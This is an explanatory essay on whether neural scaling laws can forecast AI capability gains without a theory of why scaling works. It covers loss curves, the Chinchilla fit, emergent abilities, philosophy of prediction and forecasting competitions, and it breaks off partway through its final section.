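# Can AI capability gains from scaling be predicted without a theory of why scaling works?

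## What scaling laws state and what would explain them

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that relates the scale of a neural network (its size, the amount of data it learns from, and the computation used to train it) to how well the network performs. The best-known ones describe large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict how well a much larger model will perform. This practice has guided the field since 2020, but there is still no accepted explanation of why it works, so it is unclear how far beyond the tested range the curve can be trusted.

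### Loss, parameters, data and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token slightly more likely. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

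Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of unseen text, in units called nats. At a loss of 2 nats, a model typically gives the right token about a one in seven chance. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability among the many words that could follow "She ordered a".

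Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10²³ operations.

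### The formula

The standard form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an ideal model and unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The two penalties sum to the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers fit all five constants to measured losses rather than deriving them from first principles.

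Because the penalties add, enlarging only the model leaves the data penalty where it was, and the reverse. For any compute budget there is therefore a best split between parameters and tokens. Substituting C ≈ 6ND and minimising the loss gives a best N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). A developer who follows that split gets a simpler law in compute alone:

L(C) = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

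This is a power law plus a floor. Subtract the floor, take logarithms of both sides, and it becomes log(L − E) = log K − γ log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −γ and a height that depends on K. On logarithmic axes, then, every factor of ten in compute moves the reducible loss down by the same distance, wherever on the line one starts. (If one forgets to subtract E, the line flattens out as the loss nears the floor. If one subtracts the wrong E, it bends too, and E is itself an estimate.)

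Suppose γ is 0.15, the floor is 1.70 nats, and a model today has a reducible loss of 1.00. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.15, or about 0.71.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 times | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| 100 times | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 times | 0.35 | 2.05 |

The proportional gain stays the same while the absolute gain shrinks, from 0.29 nats to 0.21 to 0.15. Halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute. The numbers are invented, but the exponent is realistic. The fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with α and β both near 0.35, implies a γ of about 0.18.

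### How researchers make a scaling law

The modern method dates to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017). They divided large datasets into nested subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, searched for the best model at each size, and plotted error against dataset size. They found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and better architectures reduced error without changing the power law's exponent. Kaplan and colleagues then applied the method to Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, and fitted power laws in parameters, data and compute, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation for how to split a compute budget between model size and data.

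They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then chose the five constants to minimise the mismatch between predicted and observed losses, giving little weight to outliers, and extrapolated to the compute budget of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. That budget was about 190 times the largest in their series of fixed-budget experiments. Their analysis pointed to a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times as much text. They built this model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The result confirmed a recommendation about how to allocate compute, which is weaker than confirming a forecast of the loss to two decimal places.

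The curve a developer needs depends on the model they plan to build. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains that fitting L(C) requires only the best result at each compute budget, whereas fitting L(N,D) requires near-optimal results across a broad grid of model sizes and datasets, with the other training settings tuned at every point. The extra work is useful because developers often deliberately depart from the split between model size and data that minimises loss for a given compute budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the smaller LLaMA-3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter, when roughly 20 would minimise the loss for the compute used. Its developers accepted less efficient training to get a small model that is cheap to run. An L(C) curve doesn't predict the loss of such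 a model, because it describes only the best split at each budget.

### A fit, a law and a theory

People use the word "law" for all of these curves, which hides a difference in how much each one supports.

The Chinchilla formula is a curve fit with five constants adjusted to bring it close to the data, so a close match is a modest achievement. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes Hoffmann's data well when fitted to all of it. The formula does worse when it is fitted to the runs that used less compute and then used to predict those that used more, and the errors grow as the gap in compute widens. The constants are also less certain than their published decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the same data and got substantially different values.

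An empirical law is a regularity that also holds in cases that weren't used to derive it. Scaling laws fit this definition fairly well. Hestness and colleagues found power laws in four different domains, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits Hoffmann's formula to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of generating it from left to right. The exponents were similar to those for ordinary language models, though the best split of compute between model size and data called for 2.2 to 6.7 times more data. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases, which scientists discovered before they could explain them. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) are more cautious in *Statistical Properties of Training &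 Generalization*. They point out that the exponents can change with how researchers pre-process the data, and that the power-law form itself may be an artifact of fits with too little freedom. How well scaling laws qualify as empirical laws therefore depends on how many kinds of model and data the evidence covers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* retells an old philosophical example that shows what a theory adds. No sphere of gold or uranium is a mile wide. Someone with enough gold could make a gold one, but a uranium sphere that size could never exist because it would exceed uranium's critical mass. Counting spheres would never reveal this difference. We need nuclear physics to explain it and to predict what would happen if someone tried to make the uranium sphere.

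For scaling, three tests separate a theory from a law that merely has a good record:

1. It derives the exponents from facts about the data, the architecture and the training method, and the derived values match the measured ones. The match is the hard part. Learning theory had long derived power laws in which error falls as the amount of data to the power 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues measured powers between 0.07 and 0.35 in real applications. For translation the figure was about 0.13, so that ten times the data leaves 74% of the error in place, where a power of 0.5 would leave 32%.
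2. It states its own limits. The kinetic theory of gases derives Boyle's law from the motion of molecules and also explains why the law fails in a dense gas, where the molecules' own volume and their mutual attraction start to matter. Fitted curves can occasionally do a little of this unaided. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their law for compute would eventually forecast a lower loss than their law for data allowed, somewhere around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. At least one of the two had to fail by then. The curves gave no way to determine which, or what would come after.
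3. It connects the exponents to other quantities that one can measure separately. Kinetic theory links the pressure of a gas to the speed of its molecules. A theory of scaling might link an exponent to some statistic of the training text that a researcher can compute without training a single large model. A change in the data would then come with a forecast of the new slope. Without such a link, a derivation can hide an adjustable constant for each new case, and then it is a curve fit again.

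No existing account passes all three. Simon and colleagues are optimists, as their title shows, but they concede that no framework can robustly predict the observed exponents in advance across realistic settings. Kaplan and colleagues listed the lack of a theory first among the caveats to their own laws, because without one it is difficult to determine when the laws can be trusted.

### Loss, task scores and capabilities

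Scaling laws predict loss, but hardly anyone outside an AI company cares about loss for its own sake. People care about task scores, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right, and beyond that about capability, meaning what a system can reliably do in the world.

A model can gain a capability with almost no change in its loss, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are ordinary words and punctuation. If one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, a model that goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to giving it 99% has more or less learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.0005 nats. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between repeated training runs at around 0.05 nats, a hundred times as much. They raised this concern themselves and compared it to economics, where the smooth growth of a whole economy doesn't show which technologies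 are behind it.

A task score is closer than loss to what people want from a model, but it behaves differently. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, guessing gets about 25% and no model can exceed 100%, so scores cannot follow a straight line on logarithmic axes for long. Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher, on the same compute budget. A score is still only a proxy, because a model that passes a law exam may be unable to handle a client's case.

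Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) build their argument on this gap in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* Their weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law in compute. Anyone can refute it by finding a loss that stops falling. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They judge it unfalsifiable as it stands, because its proponents do not specify in advance which abilities will appear or when, and because psychologists' tests, designed for humans, may not measure the same thing in a machine. They also call the weak version uninteresting on its own. That seems too harsh, given how much money developers commit based on it, but it is a fair warning that a successful forecast of loss does not yet predict anything a user would notice.

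These distinctions lead to three views of what the curves can predict. The first is that the curves are enough, because a pattern that has held over so many factors of ten is the best available guide to the next, even without an explanation. The second is that the curves can forecast loss but not abilities, because no comparably steady relation connects loss to what a model can do. The third is that even forecasts of loss are safe only under the conditions that produced the curve, and that we need an explanation to know where those conditions end.

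## The case for forecasting from the curves alone

People who forecast from the curves alone don't claim to know why scaling works. They claim that they can manage without knowing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Loss has fallen along a power law over many factors of ten in compute.
2. The same pattern has appeared with different architectures and different kinds of data.
3. Regularities with a record like that usually extend at least a little further.
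4. So a developer can forecast the loss at ten times today's compute now, without a theory of scaling.

The conclusion is more modest than it may sound. It covers one factor of ten, and it covers loss.

### The record so far

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the view plainly in 2023 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Asked why scaling works, he said that "we still don't know" and that it was almost entirely an empirical fact. He did offer a guess. Language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, so each factor of ten in scale might capture another slice of the tail. But he added that he was waving his hands, and that the guess leaves the smoothness of the curves unexplained. None of this shook his confidence in the curves. Loss, he said,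 is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, which he had not expected to see outside physics. ("Sometimes" matters here. If repeated runs differ by 0.05 nats, as Kaplan and colleagues found, a loss near 2 is good to about two figures, so he must have had more repeatable runs in mind.)

His confidence came partly from seeing the pattern in many areas. Around 2014, while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, he added layers, data and training time and saw consistent gains. He assumed this was a quirk of speech. Over the next three years he saw the same thing in Dota, a video game that OpenAI was training systems to play, and in robotics, once he allowed for how little data there was. He also told Patel that an older type of network would give a curve with a different slope. The second premise is therefore safer for the shape of the curve than for its exponent,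 and a developer who changes architecture has to measure the exponent again.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the best single piece of evidence that the curves extend to larger models. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes how OpenAI accurately forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance by extending a trend fitted to small models. Those models together took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 would need, so the forecast extended the trend across a factor of about 1,000 or more in compute. From the smallest model to GPT-4, the whole trend covers a factor of ten billion, so extending it by another factor of ten looks like a short step.

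Bowman, then at New York University and Anthropic, concludes more broadly that language models predictably get more capable with more investment, even without targeted innovation. He points to OpenAI's first three GPT models, whose designs hardly differ. The first could label text but could not generally write coherently, while the third, trained with roughly 20,000 times as much compute, was useful for a wide range of language tasks. He means that coarse overall measures are predictable, and he denies that anyone can foresee which specific skills will arrive. He also notes that scaling laws help drive investment, which is a reason to read AI companies' accounts of them with some care.

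The scaling hypothesis, as the essayist Gwern Branwen describes it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), is that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. No loss curve could establish that, but the essay also gives a smaller piece of evidence for extrapolation. Judging by other large models of the time, Branwen had expected returns to start falling off by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size and stayed on the trend, and he wrote that "the scaling curves still are not bending". Extending the curve had predicted GPT-3's performance better than a well-read observer had. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen later called GPT-3 the "crucial test", because a model that much larger than GPT-2 should have been unimpressive if scaling were bogus.

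Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he reported that the curves had still not bent. He also predicted there that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and those companies rushed to compete with it. He has since marked this as his most important wrong prediction. It illustrates how little of the future can be predicted from a loss curve, even by someone who reads it correctly.

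By 2026 it was less clear what the regularity applied to. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei what developers were now scaling. Amodei replied that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of measures that keep the arithmetic stable. He said that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, was still giving gains, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, was showing the same pattern. By his account, scores on mathematics contests rise by a roughly constant amount each time the length of training is multiplied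 by a given factor, and Anthropic sees this on many other tasks.

A list of ingredients is a weaker basis for a forecast than the loss curves because it contains no exponent from which to calculate a result. Patel objected that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law, and Amodei's answer relied partly on his own company's internal results. The four-step argument is strongest for pre-training loss, which has a long record.

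### Laws that came before their explanations

Defenders of this view can point to several laws that made good predictions long before anyone could explain them.

Johannes Kepler published his three laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619. They describe the shape of a planet's orbit, how its speed changes along the orbit, and how its period depends on its average distance from the Sun. Kepler used his astronomy to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi observed the crossing from Paris on that day. Isaac Newton didn't derive the laws from gravity until 1687. Kepler thought a force like magnetism came from the Sun and pushed the planets round. That explanation was wrong, but the error didn't make his predictions less accurate.

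Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula in 1885 for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off:

λ = 364.56 nm × n²/(n² − 4)

Setting n to 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, the four visible lines that Balmer had fitted. Setting it to 7 gives 397, where there is also a line, and larger values give other lines further into the ultraviolet. Balmer did not know why whole numbers were involved. Niels Bohr gave a reason in 1913 with a model of the atom in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits, and he calculated Balmer's constant from Planck's constant and the electron's charge and mass.

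Wright's law is the closest parallel to scaling, because it has the same mathematical form. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% with every doubling of the number built so far. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.32, so a tenfold increase in the number built roughly halves the labour per plane. Solar panels have followed a similar curve over many doublings. Economists have suggested practice, better designs and bigger factories as causes. They still disagree about how much each contributes, but companies use the curve for planning anyway.

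These cases give limited support to forecasts from scaling curves. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that scaling laws matter because they hold over many orders of magnitude, and treats them as one of the few tools in deep learning that allow real extrapolation. But he says most predictions in the field apply only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit. Balmer's formula is unusual among unexplained laws because its constant fits every hydrogen atom, while the constants in a scaling law are specific to one family of models trained in one way.

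### Whether a prediction has to explain

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. On their account, an explanation deduces an event from general laws and particular conditions. For example, copper expands when heated, and someone heated this copper rod, so it got longer. The same argument is an explanation if we make it after learning that the rod got longer, and a prediction if we make it before.

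A prediction need not explain what it predicts. The usual example is a barometer. A sharp drop in its reading means a storm is likely, but it doesn't explain the storm, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Likewise, a forecaster can deduce a model's loss from a scaling law and its compute budget without explaining that loss. An explanation also need not allow prediction. Paresis, a form of brain damage, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, so syphilis explains a case of it. Yet most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, and a doctor would be wrong to predict it for any one of them.

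Researchers choose a model's size and the amount of data, and the loss changes in response. They therefore know that scale affects loss, at least while they keep the rest of the method fixed. This makes a scaling curve more informative than a barometer, which helps predict storms even though moving its needle can't cause one. But researchers don't know why the effect is as large as it is.

A statistician's version of the argument goes further, and says that the truth can be a handicap in prediction. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from a standard formula for the average squared error of a forecast:

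expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the error that no model can remove. Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and variance is the error from estimating the model's constants from limited data. Someone who wants an explanation tries to get rid of the bias, while a forecaster tries to make the total error small and may accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more.

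Suppose a crop's yield depends heavily on rainfall and slightly on soil acidity. The true model includes both. But if the data are so noisy that the standard error on the effect of acidity is larger than the effect itself, a model that leaves out acidity makes better forecasts on average. Shmueli gives a general form of this result and lists when it tends to apply: when the data are very noisy, when the omitted effects are small, when the variables are highly correlated, and when the sample is small or the omitted variable covers only a narrow range.

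Parts of Shmueli's result fit scaling well. Large training runs are few, and model size and data usually grow together, so a theory with several quantities to estimate could easily forecast worse than a simple curve, even if the theory were true. But the result supports simple curves less strongly outside the range of the data, where a developer wants to use them, than inside it. A variable that hardly changed during the small experiments is safe to ignore when forecasting similar experiments. If it grows with compute, it may matter a great deal at ten times the scale.

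### What the forecasting competitions found

Simple extrapolation has also been tested directly against more elaborate methods. In 1979 the forecasting researchers Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published a study in which simple methods did as well as complex ones. According to MOFC's *M1 competition*, an organisers' history of the contests that followed, statisticians said the results were not possible. Makridakis responded with an open competition, reported in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982). Experts applied 24 methods to as many as 1,001 series of business, economic and demographic data, and the study compared their forecasts with what came next. The more sophisticated methods were not reliably more accurate, although one of them took an expert over an hour per series while most of the other methods ran automatically.

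All 24 methods were forms of extrapolation, so this result doesn't show that extrapolation beats explanation, although people often cite it as if it did. Earlier surveys, which Makridakis and colleagues summarise, found that methods that model causes were not necessarily more accurate than methods that extend a trend. *Forecasting Accuracy and System Complexity* (1995) cites a similar finding that large econometric models, which use many equations to represent how the parts of an economy affect each other, did no better than mechanical extrapolation with a single equation. These findings are good evidence that a mediocre explanation adds little to a forecast, but we can't infer much from them about what a theory as good as Newton's would add.

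In the later contests, simple methods lost their advantage, but methods that find patterns without a causal theory kept winning. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that machine-learning methods that treated each series separately did badly in the fourth contest, which ended in 2018. The two best entries, however, used machine learning to find patterns across many series at once. In the fifth contest, two years later, all of the top 50 methods used machine learning, according to *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024). *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) describes the success of simple methods as a finding that lasted until the fourth contest and then reversed. This empirical regularity had held for nearly forty years, but its long record did not keep it from breaking when forecasters got better methods.

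### Precedents chosen from the successes

The weakest premise is the third, that regularities with good records usually extend. Kepler, Balmer and Wright are famous because their laws held up. Kepler had earlier matched the spacing of the planets to the five regular solids, but that pattern didn't hold up, and people don't cite it as a precedent. To know whether such regularities usually extend, we would have to count the failures as well as the successes.

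To get that count, someone would have to collect regularities before knowing whether they held. The forecasting competitions come closest, since their organisers fixed the set of series and then scored every method on it. But the competitions ranked methods against each other, and a method can come first with poor forecasts if the rest are worse. The rankings don't give the probability that a trend which has held for ten orders of magnitude will hold for an eleventh.

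The record of scaling has a milder form of the same problem. Companies have reason to publish forecasts that came out right and can keep quiet about those that failed. Hindsight also affects confidence. Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he gave them about a 50% chance of leading where he hoped. He is far more certain now, largely because the trend continued.

A defender of this approach can drop the historical precedents and rely on scaling's own record, including the forecast for GPT-4. That record makes it reasonable to bet that the trend will hold for another tenfold increase in scale, if the kind of model, data and training stays the same. But the record covers only one trend, so it can't show how often trends that looked this good later bent.

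## The case that the curves predict loss but not abilities

Suppose a developer whose current model has a loss of 2.70 nats forecasts a loss of 2.41 for a model with ten times the compute, then trains it and measures 2.41. Nobody can tell from that number whether the new model can audit a company's accounts or find the flaw in a proof.

People who hold that the curves predict loss but not abilities accept the scaling laws, and may even expect the power law to hold for another factor of ten. They argue that nobody has established a rule for inferring a model's abilities from its loss, so even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict abilities.

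The obvious reply is that big increases in scale have brought new abilities so far. That's true, but it is a much looser pattern than the loss curve. It has no exponent, so nobody can calculate how many abilities the next factor of ten should bring. It could also end while the loss curve carries on. If language models mostly learn tasks that their training text already contains, new abilities will dry up once the text covers every task it is ever going to cover. Loss could still fall after that, as models got better at names, dates and turns of phrase. (Researchers disagree about whether models have this limit.)

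### Smooth loss, sudden arithmetic

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argue that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. Both can be true because loss is an average, and any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write. Some of the group, including Kaplan and McCandlish, had also written the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

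"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of abilities that improved abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters did little better than guessing on MMLU, while the full 280-billion-parameter model got 60%. A family of Google models that write computer programs hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but then the share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

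The addition result looks like the cleanest jump, but OpenAI had trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows how steeply the score rose between those sizes. Anyone who had watched the score rise from under 1% to 8% had a hint that larger gains were coming, but not of how soon. Amodei, one of the paper's co-authors, later told Patel that the probability a model gives to the right sum can climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets the sum right. Researchers still dispute how much of emergence this kind of hidden progress explains.

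Sudden jumps in ability would be less of a problem for forecasters if they had a complete list of abilities to watch. Ganguli and colleagues doubt that anyone has such a list even for a finished model, because people can give it any input they like and some abilities stay hidden until somebody tries the right one. As an example, they gave models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a task they think no language model should do. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial tool built for the purpose. Nobody had designed the models to do this. The larger models were also more biased against Black defendants, which nobody could have predicted from a loss curve.

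### Seasons and single days

Ganguli and colleagues compare specific abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Amodei used the same comparison in his 2023 interview with Patel. He said that while working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he found it very hard to predict when models would learn arithmetic or coding.

The comparison shows how an average can be steady while its parts vary widely, but it fits less well in other ways. A forecaster can use records of thousands of past January days to give sensible odds for the next one, whereas an ability appears for the first time only once. Meteorologists can also forecast single days, up to about a week ahead, by measuring the present state of the atmosphere and calculating forward from the physics. More work on seasonal averages would not have made those forecasts possible. If abilities are like single days, a more precise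 loss curve won't help much in forecasting them.

Amodei also described how loss could stay on its curve while an ability that people pay for stopped improving. Patel asked what he would conclude if scaling stalled before models reached human level, and Amodei said he would suspect the loss itself. High-level programming depends on getting a few rare tokens right, but the average gives most of its weight to common ones, so training might keep improving the style of the code and neglect what makes it work. He didn't expect this to happen.

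### What a given perplexity implies

Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is the number e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 2.70 is a perplexity of about 15, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.41 is a perplexity of about 11. Perplexity is easier to picture than loss, but it is no more informative about what the model can do.

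In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who had led work on AI safety at OpenAI, were debating online how smooth AI progress would be. While they discussed a system that learned Atari games from very little play, Yudkowsky remarked in passing that comparing the perplexity of GPT-3 with that of GPT-2 would give a "pretty meaningless concept" of how far ahead GPT-3 was. He wanted a figure such as how much more compute the older method would have needed to perform as well. That is a better unit, but it still doesn't measure what GPT-3 can do.

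Yudkowsky made his more general argument in September, when he and Christiano discussed an essay of Christiano's. He granted that one can always find something continuous underneath a development, but denied that the outcome must also be continuous. One of his examples was a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more but grows if the average is 1.001. Someone plotting only that average would see a smooth line through the point where the reaction begins to grow.

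Christiano instead expected models to get more useful with each doubling in "a pretty smooth way", with bad coding assistants followed by slightly less bad ones, and he offered to bet on it. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would measure. Christiano suggested the compute needed for a fixed task, or the quality of a system's output for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky replied that the compute would be interesting to measure but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important. His question was fair, but no evidence could count against a sceptic's view if the sceptic rejected every proposed measure.

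A small improvement in predicting each token can produce a large improvement on a long task. In *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert imagines a task in which a model has to get 1,000 tokens right in a row. If it gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰. Raising per-token accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% therefore raises the success rate from 36.8% to about 90%, while the loss falls by only about 0.0009 nats per token.

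This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model always fails at the same step because it lacks one particular skill, making the other 999 steps more reliable won't help it complete the task. Even where the assumption holds, a forecaster would need to know the model's loss on that task's tokens to about the fourth decimal place, but a scaling law gives the average over all text. Lambert expects loss to keep falling but is unsure how that will affect behaviour. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* says there is "no way to know what this may unlock".

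### Whether the scaling hypothesis is falsifiable

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin turn this complaint into an argument about scientific method. They use it to conclude that the weak scaling hypothesis, which is about loss, is falsifiable but uninteresting, while the strong one, which is about new abilities, is not falsifiable as it stands. Some of their premises are weaker than others.

The case begins with the claim that anyone can check whether loss fits a power law. That claim needs a small qualification. A scaling law with a floor flattens eventually, so a researcher who may re-estimate the floor after a disappointing result can explain away much of the flattening. The weak hypothesis, that loss follows a power law, is properly falsifiable only when its holder states the constants, including the floor, before the training run.

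They call the power law uninteresting because hardly anyone would care whether it failed if loss had no connection with abilities. That may be true, but it only shows that the law is interesting because of that connection. Ganguli and colleagues, who emphasize the surprises more than most, still report that, on average, lower loss goes with better performance on many tasks.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the expected connection to what they call the compression hypothesis. To predict text it has never seen, a model can't rely on memory and has to compress the regularities behind the text, and the best compression may amount to a simulation of the world that produced the text. Their evidence includes a network trained on the board game Othello, which forms an internal representation of the board and uses it to choose moves. But they point out that the hypothesis needs measurements of how complex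 trained models are, and researchers have done little to provide them. Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives a reason to expect more abilities from a lower loss but doesn't identify which ability will come next.

Under the definition they adopt, an emergent ability must appear sharply and unpredictably. They argue that once unpredictability is part of the hypothesis, the only claim left to test is that larger models may have new abilities, which no result could refute.

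This conflates two claims. One is that new abilities will appear as loss falls. No failure can refute it, because its defenders can always say the abilities will appear after the next tenfold increase in scale. The other is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear or when. That claim is easy to refute in principle, by repeatedly naming abilities in advance and being right.

Naming an ability, a test and a scale replaces the strong hypothesis with a better one that can be falsified, rather than making the strong hypothesis itself falsifiable. Suppose someone predicts that a model trained with 10²⁷ operations will solve 80% of a fixed set of contract-law problems, on which no model below 10²⁶ operations solves more than 10%. This prediction is falsifiable. But if the model fails, only this prediction is refuted, and a believer in emergence can still say that the ability will come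 later. If the model succeeds, and such successes become routine, the abilities were predictable after all. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin seem to want researchers to make this replacement, since they ask them to register their predictions and choice of metrics before seeing any results.

Naming a test doesn't remove their other worry, that the test might not measure the ability. Psychologists trust tests of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe, partly because different tests give consistent results in humans and other great apes. Evolution also gives a reason to expect that capacity in animals that compete and cooperate with each other. Language models have no such history, so a high score might mean something else. This is a serious problem for claims about general faculties such as intelligence, but it matters less for practical work. A company that wants to know whether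 a model can fix its software can decide what counts as fixed without settling what machine intelligence is for.

### Predictable in aggregate

Defenders of the curves can argue that the total number of abilities can be forecast even if individual abilities are hard to forecast. A life insurer doesn't know which customers will die this year but can estimate how many will. Suppose models start to pass each of 200 tasks at some level of compute, and these levels are spread evenly, on a log scale, over a 10,000-fold range. If the levels are independent, each tenfold increase in compute within that range brings about 50 new passes, give or take roughly 6, even though nobody can predict which tasks they will be.

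An investor may need only a forecast of overall improvement. As Ganguli and colleagues note, the owner of a search engine doesn't have to know which queries a better model will improve, because revenue depends on the average. But a regulator worried about one dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, learns very little from a forecast that a model will pass 50 more tests if it doesn't identify which ones.

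The assumption that the tasks are independent is also the weak point. If 40 of them depend on one underlying skill, they will arrive together, and the total will jump too. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his September exchange with Christiano. He said that a fairly small change in brain design took humans far beyond chimpanzees in many domains at once, and that many abilities had also seemed to appear together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano's essay offers an answer to the point about chimpanzees. Evolution wasn't selecting for general usefulness, he argues, but AI developers are working hard to increase it, so they should find the partial gains along the way.

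A forecasting trial could decide between these positions. Before a large training run, someone other than the developer would choose a few hundred tasks and set the scoring rules. Many should be tasks on which existing models score near zero, because it is too easy to predict that a score of 70% will rise. Forecasters would then publish an expected average score and a probability of success on each task.

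If the average came out about right but the probabilities for individual tasks did no better than giving every task the same odds, abilities would be predictable in aggregate but not individually. If the individual probabilities did much better than that, the result would count against the whole view that abilities are unpredictable. The best evidence for that view would be a badly wrong average when the loss was exactly on its curve. The trial would have to cover several increases in scale, because all the tasks in one run depend on the same model and the predictions for them could all be wrong together.

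## The case that only an explanation shows where a curve ends

Even a forecaster who cares only about loss has to assume that the curve will continue, and some people doubt that the curve's own record can justify this. They don't claim that it is about to bend. Their argument is about what anyone can know from the record alone:

1. A regularity holds only under certain conditions.
2. Nobody can read those conditions off a record of successes, because they held throughout it.
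3. A run at ten times the scale is new, so it may break one of them.
4. Without an explanation, a forecaster can't name the conditions, and so can't check whether the next run meets them.

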